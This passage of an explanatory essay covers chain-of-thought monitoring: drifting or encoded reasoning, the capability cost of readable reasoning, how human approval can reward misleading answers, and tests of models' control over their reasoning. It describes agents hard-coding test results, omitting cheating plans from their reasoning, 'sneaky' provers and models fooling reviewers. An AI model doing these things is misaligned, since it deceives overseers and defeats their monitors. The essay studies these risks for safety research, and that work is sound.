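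This is good evidence about that model's shorthand, but it doesn't explain o3. In the discussion below the post, a researcher who had studied o3 says that it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in ordinary web text. The odd words were also more common in hard science questions than in tests for scheming. The researcher adds that some terms had already acquired new meanings before safety training began.

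The repetition seems to have a different cause. The same researcher attributes it mostly to later safety training, which included fine-tuning on chains of thought. The sceptics in the discussion agree that the repetition probably wasn't useful. One of them points to a passage where a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, which would be a very inefficient code.

They still disagree about whether semantic drift is the normal result of outcome training. The sceptics argue that most other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, write much more ordinary English. The o3 researcher replies that those companies may have trained the reasoning to look readable, which outsiders can't check without more public information about training. The readability of finished models therefore can't settle the question. To settle it, outsiders would need chains of thought from before and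 after each stage of training.

Drift is a problem for a monitor even if the model hasn't developed a new language. People's private notes can be unreadable to others without containing a secret, and a model's shorthand could likewise obscure a plan to hard-code the invoice totals. But drift is easier to notice than steganography, because a monitor can usually detect that it can't interpret the text. A company could then hold back the agent's work until someone has checked it.

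### Encoding and omission

If the invoice agent hard-codes the totals and a monitor finds no sign of a plan in its reasoning, the agent may have encoded the plan in the text or left it out.

Researchers can often tell whether an agent's plan to cheat is encoded in its written reasoning or absent from it by editing the text. If the agent cheated much less after they paraphrased its reasoning, that would suggest encoding, provided the paraphrasing didn't disrupt honest repairs too. If the agent cheated just as often after they deleted the reasoning, the plan probably wasn't in the text.

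So far, researchers have found models omitting their reasoning much more often than encoding it. Models that followed easy hints usually didn't mention them, and Baker and colleagues' agent learned to cheat without writing down its plan. Nobody showed that the harmless text it produced encoded the plan. OpenAI likewise found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. The company saw no steganographic reasoning, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

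A paraphraser can scramble a message hidden in the agent's wording, but if the agent never wrote about the stored totals, paraphrasing won't reveal the omission.

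## What readable reasoning costs in capability

A model that has to reason readably may do worse work, which researchers call the legibility tax. Suppose the invoice agent usually finds the bug in ten minutes but needs twelve when it has to write clear English. The company then pays a fifth more for the same repair. Requiring clear English might also make the agent miss some bugs it would otherwise have found, no matter how much computing time the company pays for.

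It matters a great deal whether requiring readable reasoning means a model needs more compute to reach the same capability, or limits the capability it can ever reach. Most experiments compare models trained with and without the requirement after a fixed amount of training. The model with the requirement scores a little lower, but these results don't show whether it would catch up with more compute.

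### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from final answers with no rule about language, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When the company trained R1, it added a reward for consistency, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

A 400-word chain of thought with 380 English words earns a language reward of 0.95, which DeepSeek added to the model's other rewards. If a correct answer is worth one point, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English scores 1, while a correct answer reasoned half in English scores 1.5. The language reward therefore seldom outweighs correctness and mostly affects how attempts rank when they are all correct or all wrong.

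To test how rewarding a model for keeping to one language affects its capability, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well at mathematics and did slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek shows the coding loss on a graph without giving a figure for it.

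There are numbers for the full-sized models, but the comparison is much less controlled. The middle column below shows an intermediate version of R1 that was trained on a few thousand readable examples and then with reinforcement learning that included the language reward.

| Test | R1-Zero | Intermediate R1 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
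| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the olympiad and science questions, but it was far better at programming. The models also differed in their training data, so readability may explain little of either difference. Even so, the table makes a large, general loss of capability unlikely.

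The loss in capability probably depends on which language the model must reason in. DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes reasoned in English when the user had written in neither English nor Chinese, and suspects that the model reasons best in those two languages because they dominated its early training. Requiring a model to reason in Swahili might therefore reduce its capability more than requiring English.

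### Making solutions easy to check

Text can be in English and still be very hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured how much capability a model loses when its solutions are made checkable. They used school maths problems and two models from the GPT-4 family, a prover that wrote solutions and a verifier that judged them. The prover had about a thousand times the verifier's pretraining compute.

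*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of its work, describes a prover trained at first only for correct answers. The prover became very accurate, but it also began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained provers.

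Kirchner and colleagues then trained the models through a repeated game:

1. The verifier studies a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles, which the prompt assigns. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
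3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including the wrong ones that fooled it. They reset both models to their original weights and start the next round.

In each round, the verifier trains on the tricks that worked in the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to keep finding subtler mistakes. By the end, the helpful prover was much better at maths than the original model, and people judged its solutions as accurately as the original's. But its accuracy had risen only about half as much as that of the prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other prover's at 80%.

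Some of those 20 points probably come from the training method. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues compared the verifier's score for a solution with the average score of the batch. A helpful solution above the average got the difference as a reward if it was correct and as a penalty if it was wrong. Any solution below the average got −1, right or wrong. A correct solution slightly less convincing than average therefore got −1, while a wrong one that beat the average by 0.3 got only −0.3. They chose this rule because training went less well under a rule that put correctness first. They also suspect that the helpful prover lost some accuracy late in each round because it shared its weights with the sneaky one, which was learning to give wrong answers.

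The loss of capability also seems to depend on how weak the verifier is. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover did well at maths but wrote solutions that people found hard to check. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced a weak prover. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor training settings caused both results.

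The game constrains content as well as form, because the verifier scores what a solution says and concludes. The game also makes one text serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might have led them to overestimate the tax, and proposed having one model solve the problem and another make its working readable.

Kim and Lee built such a system from much smaller models. They trained a solver for correctness, then used a similar game to train a translator to rewrite the solver's work without changing its answer. The solver got 57.0% of school maths problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained in their version of the original game got 22.3%, though it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score. Kim and Lee saw the translations become shorter and better organised but didn't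 test whether people could check them more easily.

Translation almost eliminates the capability lost by requiring checkable answers, but it does little to help a monitor see what the model was thinking. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, and 99.8% did. The solver's own working can stay as unreadable as before. For example, a translator could turn the invoice agent's patch into a clear explanation for engineers to check without mentioning that the agent had first looked for a way around the tests.

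### Paying with longer reasoning

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a way to get readable reasoning without giving up accuracy. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at high effort could match a larger model reasoning at low effort and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing in total.

In a made-up example, the large model needs 500 tokens to repair an invoice, at four units of computing per token, or 2,000 units. The small model needs 3,000 tokens at one unit each, or 3,000 units. With the small model, the company uses 50% more computing for an equally good repair and gets six times as much text to monitor.

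This trade works only for tasks that the smaller model can do. A company that already runs its largest model at full effort has no bigger reasoning budget to give a smaller one. If it switches anyway, it can no longer make the hardest repairs, so it loses capability instead of just paying more.

Developers more often make the opposite trade and train models to write less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* measured the effect on GPT-OSS-120B with a 0-to-4 score that combines legibility and coverage. After 200 training steps with a length penalty, the score on GPQA Diamond fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Further training to make the reasoning more informative about the output recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. If the penalty had cut a typical chain of thought from 1,000 tokens to 500, the extra training would have lengthened it to about 600.

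Giving up a fifth of the savings thus recovered more than half of the lost monitorability. On AIME problems, giving up 27.5% of the savings recovered only 23.6% of the loss. Fuller reasoning cost more in this experiment, but task performance held steady or improved on both AIME and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

### Reasoning without words

These experiments compare readable text with shorter or messier text. The capability lost by requiring readable reasoning could be much larger if models reasoned better without text.

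The main reason to expect readable reasoning to reduce capability is that text carries much less information than a model's internal state. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picks each token from about 50,000 options, so a token carries at most 16 bits. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the internal state behind that choice is 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Many of those bits are probably noise, but the state can still record, for instance, that two next steps looked almost equally good, while the token records only the one the model picked.

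Attention also gives a model access to some of its earlier internal states, but *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) points out that these don't include the deepest ones.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without putting each step into words. The model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. After a fixed number of these states, called continuous thoughts, the model goes back to writing words.

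Hao and colleagues tested Coconut partly on puzzles about invented creatures, where the model has to follow a chain of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" to the right category. In one puzzle, the model's most probable first step after one continuous thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second thought, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different first step. A model that wrote down its most probable first step would have continued from "lempus". The researchers conclude that a continuous thought can keep several routes open at once.

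The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Method | School maths | Creature puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same gradual training, but no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Most of Coconut's gain on the puzzles came from its training schedule, so the 97.0% is weaker evidence for reasoning without words than it looks. The training starts with written solutions and replaces one written step at a time with continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues also trained a model by removing the written steps on the same schedule without replacing them, and it did almost as well (bottom row).

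On the maths problems, the continuous thoughts clearly helped, but written steps helped more, though they used 25 tokens per problem compared with about 8 for the continuous thoughts. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a likely reason. Writing a token commits the model to one path, which risks an early mistake but allows precise calculation.

Continuous thoughts also make training harder. When Hao and colleagues left out the gradual schedule, accuracy on the maths problems fell to 14.4%, lower than when the model answered immediately, so the model needed written reasoning during training to learn to reason without it. Training is also slow, because the model has to compute each thought before it can start the next, whereas an ordinary model can process all the steps of a written solution in parallel.

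### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers run the same layers more than once, which is another way to do more computation without writing more text. Researchers call this recurrent depth. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, so it does the computation of 44 layers while storing the weights of only 22.

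Looping like this adds only a fixed amount of hidden depth per token, whereas Coconut's hidden reasoning grows with every continuous thought. Developers could therefore give up feedback between positions and still keep any gains from looping.

Whether looping improves a model depends on what the researchers hold fixed. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept the computation per token the same and replaced separate layers with repeated ones, so their looped models had fewer parameters. They estimated a model's effective size as

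effective size = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the loop,

where r is the number of passes. If a repeated layer were as good as a new one, the exponent would be 1, and if repetition were useless it would be 0. With four passes, the looped layers do four times the work but count as only 1.9 times their size. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, at the training cost of an ordinary model with a billion.

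*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, reached a more favourable result by also keeping the number of parameters the same. It used mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters on each token, so adding parameters requires little extra computation. As Raschka explains, the researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the network narrower to offset the added computation, and added experts to restore its size. In models of up to 54 billion parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary), looping reduced the training computation needed for a given quality of prediction by 6.8% to 18.0%, so a developer that refused to loop would need about 7% to 22% more.

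Looping seems to improve reasoning more than knowledge. *SMELT* found the biggest improvement in code. Raschka describes *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step maths. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites several earlier projects in which looping helped most on reasoning tasks. Models now write long chains of thought for these tasks, so better looping could eventually replace some of that writing.

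*Parcae* (2026) found that adding loops to a finished model brings smaller and smaller gains. Raschka reports that in a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, performance on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, though performance in maths and programming kept improving.

Recent designs combine written tokens with feedback between positions. *Full-bandwidth transformer* mixes the model's last internal state with the token it has just written to form the next input. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it no longer has to pass all its information forward in words. The researchers found that this improved performance as much as training on substantially more data. Their 1-billion-parameter model also wrote shorter solutions to maths problems without losing accuracy, but according to Raschka, the solutions were no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow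 instructions. *Attention Latent Feedback* (November 2026) extends the idea by also feeding back results from individual parts of the layers.

The strongest evidence at scale is therefore for looping the middle layers twice, but a model that does this still depends on text for long reasoning. The evidence for feedback between positions comes from far smaller models. None of these studies trained a frontier model both with and without the change. GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops its layers, but Raschka credits its progress mainly to better training methods and data. Nobody outside the leading companies can say what a frontier model would gain by giving up written reasoning.

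### How to find a ceiling

In theory, readable text can express any computation if it is long enough. In Li and colleagues' proof, the model writes one step for each gate of a Boolean circuit, and a person can read a step such as "gate 7 is true because gates 3 and 5 are true". But nobody could follow a billion such steps, and writing them would take longer than customers would wait.

Readable reasoning could also limit capability in practice when a task depends on judgements that are hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain. A model can make one such judgement within a single forward pass and write down the result. It would be at a disadvantage if it had to combine many such judgements, each depending on details of the previous one that words don't capture.

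To look for a ceiling, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same data and computing budget, requiring only one to reason readably. They would then test both on hard problems with checkable answers, gradually increasing the computing allowed per problem. The invented results below show why testing with only one amount of computing per problem isn't enough.

| Computing per problem | No rule | Readable, with a higher bill | Readable, with a lower ceiling |
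|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 units | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 units | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 8 units | 70% | 60% | 46% |
| 16 units | 80% | 70% | 46% |

In the third column, the readable model can always match the unconstrained model, but it needs twice as much computing to do so. In the last column, the readable model stops improving. The two cases look identical at one or two units of computing per problem.

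A flat line could mean the readable model needed more training, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with longer training and larger models. The evidence for a ceiling would be convincing if the line stayed flat and the model without the rule kept solving problems the readable model failed to solve in hundreds of attempts. The researchers would also have to count the resources any translator uses, and check that people or weaker models can still follow the readable model's reasoning on the hardest problems.

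### Why a small tax can matter

Even a small added cost is a problem for a company with competitors. If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models and readable reasoning adds 10%, it pays an extra $1 billion. Its customers care about the result and usually can't see the raw chain of thought. The company bears the whole cost of readable reasoning, while much of the benefit of catching a dangerous model goes to everyone else. A rival that drops the requirement can charge less or put the savings into a larger model. Companies therefore have a strong reason to make any promise about readable reasoning together.

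Competition can also lead a company to abandon reasoning in text because it overestimates how much its rivals have gained by doing so. Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, and linked this to its hidden reasoning. Raschka quotes Pachocki as replying that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Published measurements of the tax would make that mistake less likely, but the companies able to measure it at full scale also have commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

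## What human approval costs in capability

Requiring readable reasoning mostly makes a model use more computation to reach the same answer. Rewarding a model for answers that people approve of can do more damage, because if people approve of a wrong answer, further training makes the model less accurate. Critics of content constraints say that a model trained on approval therefore cannot exceed human judgement, which is true in a narrower sense than it sounds.

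### When training favours the false answer

Suppose the invoice agent has to explain the bug as well as fix it. The true cause is the company's odd rounding rule, but reviewers find this far-fetched and accept that explanation only 30% of the time. They accept a false explanation, which blames the code that adds up the items, 60% of the time. At first the agent gives the true explanation in 80% of its attempts. The company keeps the explanations that reviewers accept and trains the agent to imitate them.

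Each round of training halves the ratio of true to false explanations (0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5). The ratio starts at 4 to 1 and falls to 1 to 1 after two rounds and 1 to 8 after five. By then the agent gives the true explanation only 11% of the time.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind makes this worse, because they share a mistake and averaging removes only random ones. A panel of three that decides by majority would accept the true explanation 22% of the time and the false one 65%, so the ratio of true to false explanations would fall by two-thirds in each round.

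Approval training favours whichever answer reviewers accept more often on each question, so a typical reviewer's accuracy doesn't cap the model's. Suppose that on 90% of questions, reviewers accept the true answer 70% of the time and the best false one 40% of the time. With enough training, the model could learn to give the true answer to all of those questions, even though reviewers reject it 30% of the time. It could also give answers that no reviewer could have found, as long as reviewers recognise them as right. On the other 10% of questions, a false answer is more convincing, so the model can't learn to give the true one from approval alone.

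### Two reporters that earn the same approval

If a model learns to tell the truth on questions that people judge well, nobody can count on it to do the same on questions that they judge badly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and choose plans that seem to end well.

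A plan too complicated for people to follow might end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a false picture of it. To predict that picture, the predictor has to infer that someone will tamper with the camera, so the information is somewhere in the network even though it doesn't appear in the video.

To extract the predictor's knowledge, developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training.

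The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor recorded what is at every point in space, the translator might find the diamond and would report that it is inside a robber's bag. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | What a person would say |
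|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training set contains only the first two cases, the reporters give identical answers, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people make mistakes in the training set, training favours the simulator because it copies them. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and a faked picture fools them in ten. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 990.

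Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one attempt to tell the reporters apart. The simulator needs only the video, so developers might reward a reporter whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without being more truthful.

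The two reporters also show that approval may limit what people get from a model more than what the model can work out. An invoice agent could identify the rounding rule as the cause of an error but still blame the addition code because reviewers prefer that explanation. The company would then not get the right explanation, even though the agent had found it.

### An experiment on human feedback, and a challenge to it

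Companies have long trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the main model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

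The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They did this once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on ratings from a public chatbot website. They trained another model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

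| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three. The trained model backed its wrong answers with invented evidence that people found convincing, and it argued more consistently than before. The programming model's wrong programs became more tangled, so the students relied on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones. In a comparison run, models trained on correctness misled people far less often.

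But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the experiment's code and found serious flaws. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model saw fewer than 500 tokens of each, which wasn't enough to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer even when the main model found it. The main model could therefore learn almost nothing except how to sound right.

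Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer main model, giving both the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, it did little better than guessing. They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but didn't test whether this explained the result.

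The percentages in the table are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but the two studies together support the argument about acceptance rates. When the grader had the passage, true answers could get more reward than false ones, and the model became more accurate. Without the passage, the grader could reward little except persuasion. Wen's defence was that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the story's full text either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. Still, reviewers of real work often lack much of the evidence, as when an engineer approves a patch without reading the rest of the program.

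Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, though with feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

### When the experts were wrong or undecided

Wen and colleagues' reviewers had only minutes, but experts with far more time also reject correct answers. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and their own solutions, for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

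Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these, Astra's answer turned out to be right every time. If a company had used the original solutions as a training reward, it would have penalized Astra for each of these correct answers and rewarded a model that made the specialist's mistake. Chandra and colleagues describe finding these errors only where Astra disagreed with the solution, so mistakes that Astra and a specialist both made could remain.

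*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts also found broken evaluations when they regraded other leading physics benchmarks. But deferring to the model wouldn't be safe either. Without web access, Astra dismissed two solvable problems as impossible, and some weaker models made mistakes that an expert would have spotted at once.

In mathematics, experts have recently accepted surprising results before they understood them. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. It concerns the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. If it is true, the time any method needs to solve this problem must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other results about which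 problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it is false, including a version for the proof assistant Lean.

A reviewer who had seen only the conclusion would probably have rejected it. But within days, the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it was safe to assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was "toast", despite not having verified the proof. Two other researchers had already posted simpler versions, and a month later Cook reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Researchers came to understand the result after it appeared, and a model trained only on what experts already found plausible might never have produced it.

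The polynomial Hirsch conjecture differs because experts had no settled opinion to overturn. A polytope is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The conjecture said that a fairly short path along its edges joins any two corners, with a length limited by some polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of facets (flat sides). Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026.

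Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true and others had expected it to be false, but most wouldn't have bet either way. Their approval would have guided training little better than a coin toss. Geometric intuition wouldn't have helped much either, since the smallest counterexample in the proof reportedly has so many dimensions that writing out the number would take 10¹⁹ zeros. Huiberts hadn't looked at the proof, but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

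### Where models still trail their judges

Human approval limits a model's capability only when the model can produce better answers than its judges can recognise. Astra seems to have reached that point in physics calculations, but people can still teach it something about choosing what to research.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models in *TASTE* on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model picked the proposal that experts preferred 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper estimates that people would pick it 77% of the time, so a model trained on these preferences could improve a lot before it matched its judges. But people would still disagree with the experts on almost a quarter of the pairs, and there is no answer key to show who is right.

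*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Expert reviewers who didn't know who had written the proposals gave the worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The paper takes this as a sign that the ideas were weak, not that people had overlooked good ones.

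The experts' low ratings of the unusual ideas are probably right in most cases, since most unusual ideas are bad. But if a few were excellent and the experts couldn't see why, the ratings would look much the same. AI proposals as a whole trailed the human papers most on expected success, which only carrying out the research could test. Training a model on such ratings would discourage bad ideas, along with any good ones that experts fail to recognise.

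### Replacing the reviewers or helping them

Developers don't need human approval as a reward when a test or proof checker can verify whether an answer is right. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is surprising or obvious.

A weak test can miss the same errors that reviewers miss, though. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs using a test they had designed to imitate people who check only simple cases, and training on that reward produced programs that fooled those people.

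Many important judgements also have no test. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists have to build a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations before there is a number to check. *PHYRD* (2026) notes that even numerical agreement doesn't show that the argument behind the number is valid.

Developers can try to help reviewers with these judgements. Reviewers only have to accept the true answer more often than the false one, even if they still make mistakes and couldn't find the answer themselves. If a second model showed the invoice reviewers a worked example in which the rounding rule produces the wrong total, they might accept the true explanation 60% of the time and the false one 30%. Starting from the same 4 to 1, the ratio of true to false explanations would double in each round instead of halving. Besides debate, Wen and colleagues list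 other kinds of help, including breaking a task into parts, generating test cases and having a model criticise the answer. They also complain that few researchers have checked whether such help works on subtle errors that are likely to mislead people.

The physics specialists show that people can change their minds when a disagreement makes them recheck their work. But rechecking takes experts' time, and training needs judgements on far more answers than experts can reconsider. Developers therefore usually train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements, and it learns any mistakes in those judgements. A persuasive assistant could also lead people to accept false answers more often.

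Christiano and colleagues doubt that giving reviewers better evidence will always be enough. In the SmartVault, the obvious remedy is to install more cameras that watch one another. They think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because the AI would still be searching for plans that look good on every camera.

### When a ceiling is worth having

Some researchers would deliberately accept a ceiling on capability, because a strategy that people can't foresee may be a brilliant solution or a way of cheating them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a training method that gives up both kinds of strategy.

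In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's early steps get credit for rewards that arrive later:

credit for a step = its own reward + all the rewards that follow.

This teaches the agent to plan ahead, including towards rewards that it shouldn't be able to get. MONA cuts off the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

credit for a step = its own reward + the overseer's approval.

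The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the chances of later success. The eventual outcome never changes the step's credit. The agent can still learn to take steps that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

Suppose the invoice agent may write its own tests before it repairs the function, and the final reward depends on passing them. The agent gets no separate reward for its first step, whatever that step is.

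| First step | Average final reward | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Write feeble tests that stored totals will pass | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Investigate the rounding rule | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Check the code that adds up the items | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours writing weak tests. MONA favours checking the addition code, because the overseer sees no good reason to write weak tests and the reward they bring later doesn't count. But the overseer also sees little point in looking at the rounding rule, so the agent won't learn to start there, even though doing so usually leads to a real repair. As a result, the company prevents the cheating but loses most of its successful repairs.

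Farquhar and colleagues argue that this also removes a reason for opaque strategies, since a step gets no extra approval if the overseer can't see its purpose. The agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing a repair that only looks right, but they consider this easier to deal with than a scheme spread over many steps. Developers can choose how much of the agent's foresight comes from ordinary training and how much from approval. They could strictly limit the foresight that comes from ordinary training for an agent that controls a company's servers, and loosen that limit for an agent that works on mathematics in isolation.

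The limit that human approval places on an agent's capability can rise as people learn. If an engineer finds out that a rounding rule caused a bug, the overseer can approve of checking that rule next time, and the agent can then learn to do so. The agent's progress therefore depends on how fast people come to understand its work, which is both the purpose of the method and its main drawback.

Competition could make that loss of capability hard to accept. Christiano and colleagues considered not building systems that choose plans people can't follow, but worried that if such plans worked very well, someone would have a strong incentive to build those systems anyway.

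## Whether reasoning stays readable as models improve

A model can stop revealing its plans in its reasoning even when it has no incentive to hide them. It may no longer need to write them down, or it may have become better at controlling what it writes. Tests in 2026 found signs of both. Supporters of leaving reasoning ungraded argue that it gives a model no incentive to hide its plans, but researchers now disagree about whether it keeps reasoning readable or only delays the loss of readability.

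### How OpenAI measures control

If the invoice agent could plan to fool the tests while keeping the plan out of its written reasoning, a monitor of that reasoning would be useless. This is hard to test directly because researchers would need a model that is really trying to evade them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) describes a simpler test, CoT-Control, which measures whether a model can follow a user's instructions about its own chain of thought.

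The test has over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from one of five existing benchmarks with an instruction for the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, using only lowercase letters, or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's CoT controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so they hadn't simply misunderstood. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would improve control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as writing without spaces between words.

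Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off with size. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. One small open model's score dropped by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. These declines were encouraging because longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning were two of the main ways companies were improving their models.

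OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. The company called the test an early warning and promised to report the results for future models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also cautioned that the test might overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to evade a monitor, because a model may control some features of its text much better than others.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

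The warning came six months later, in the GPT-6 Astra system card, which put Astra's control over its chain of thought at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer reasoning is harder to control, but OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, so the increase wasn't simply a result of Astra writing less. Control rose on all three sets of questions and for all eight kinds of instruction. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

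One instruction was to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem about decaying particles. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether and how to comply, but didn't do so. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of prose, apparently to avoid alternating letters. Astra wrote its whole derivation in alternating case. All three got the right answer.

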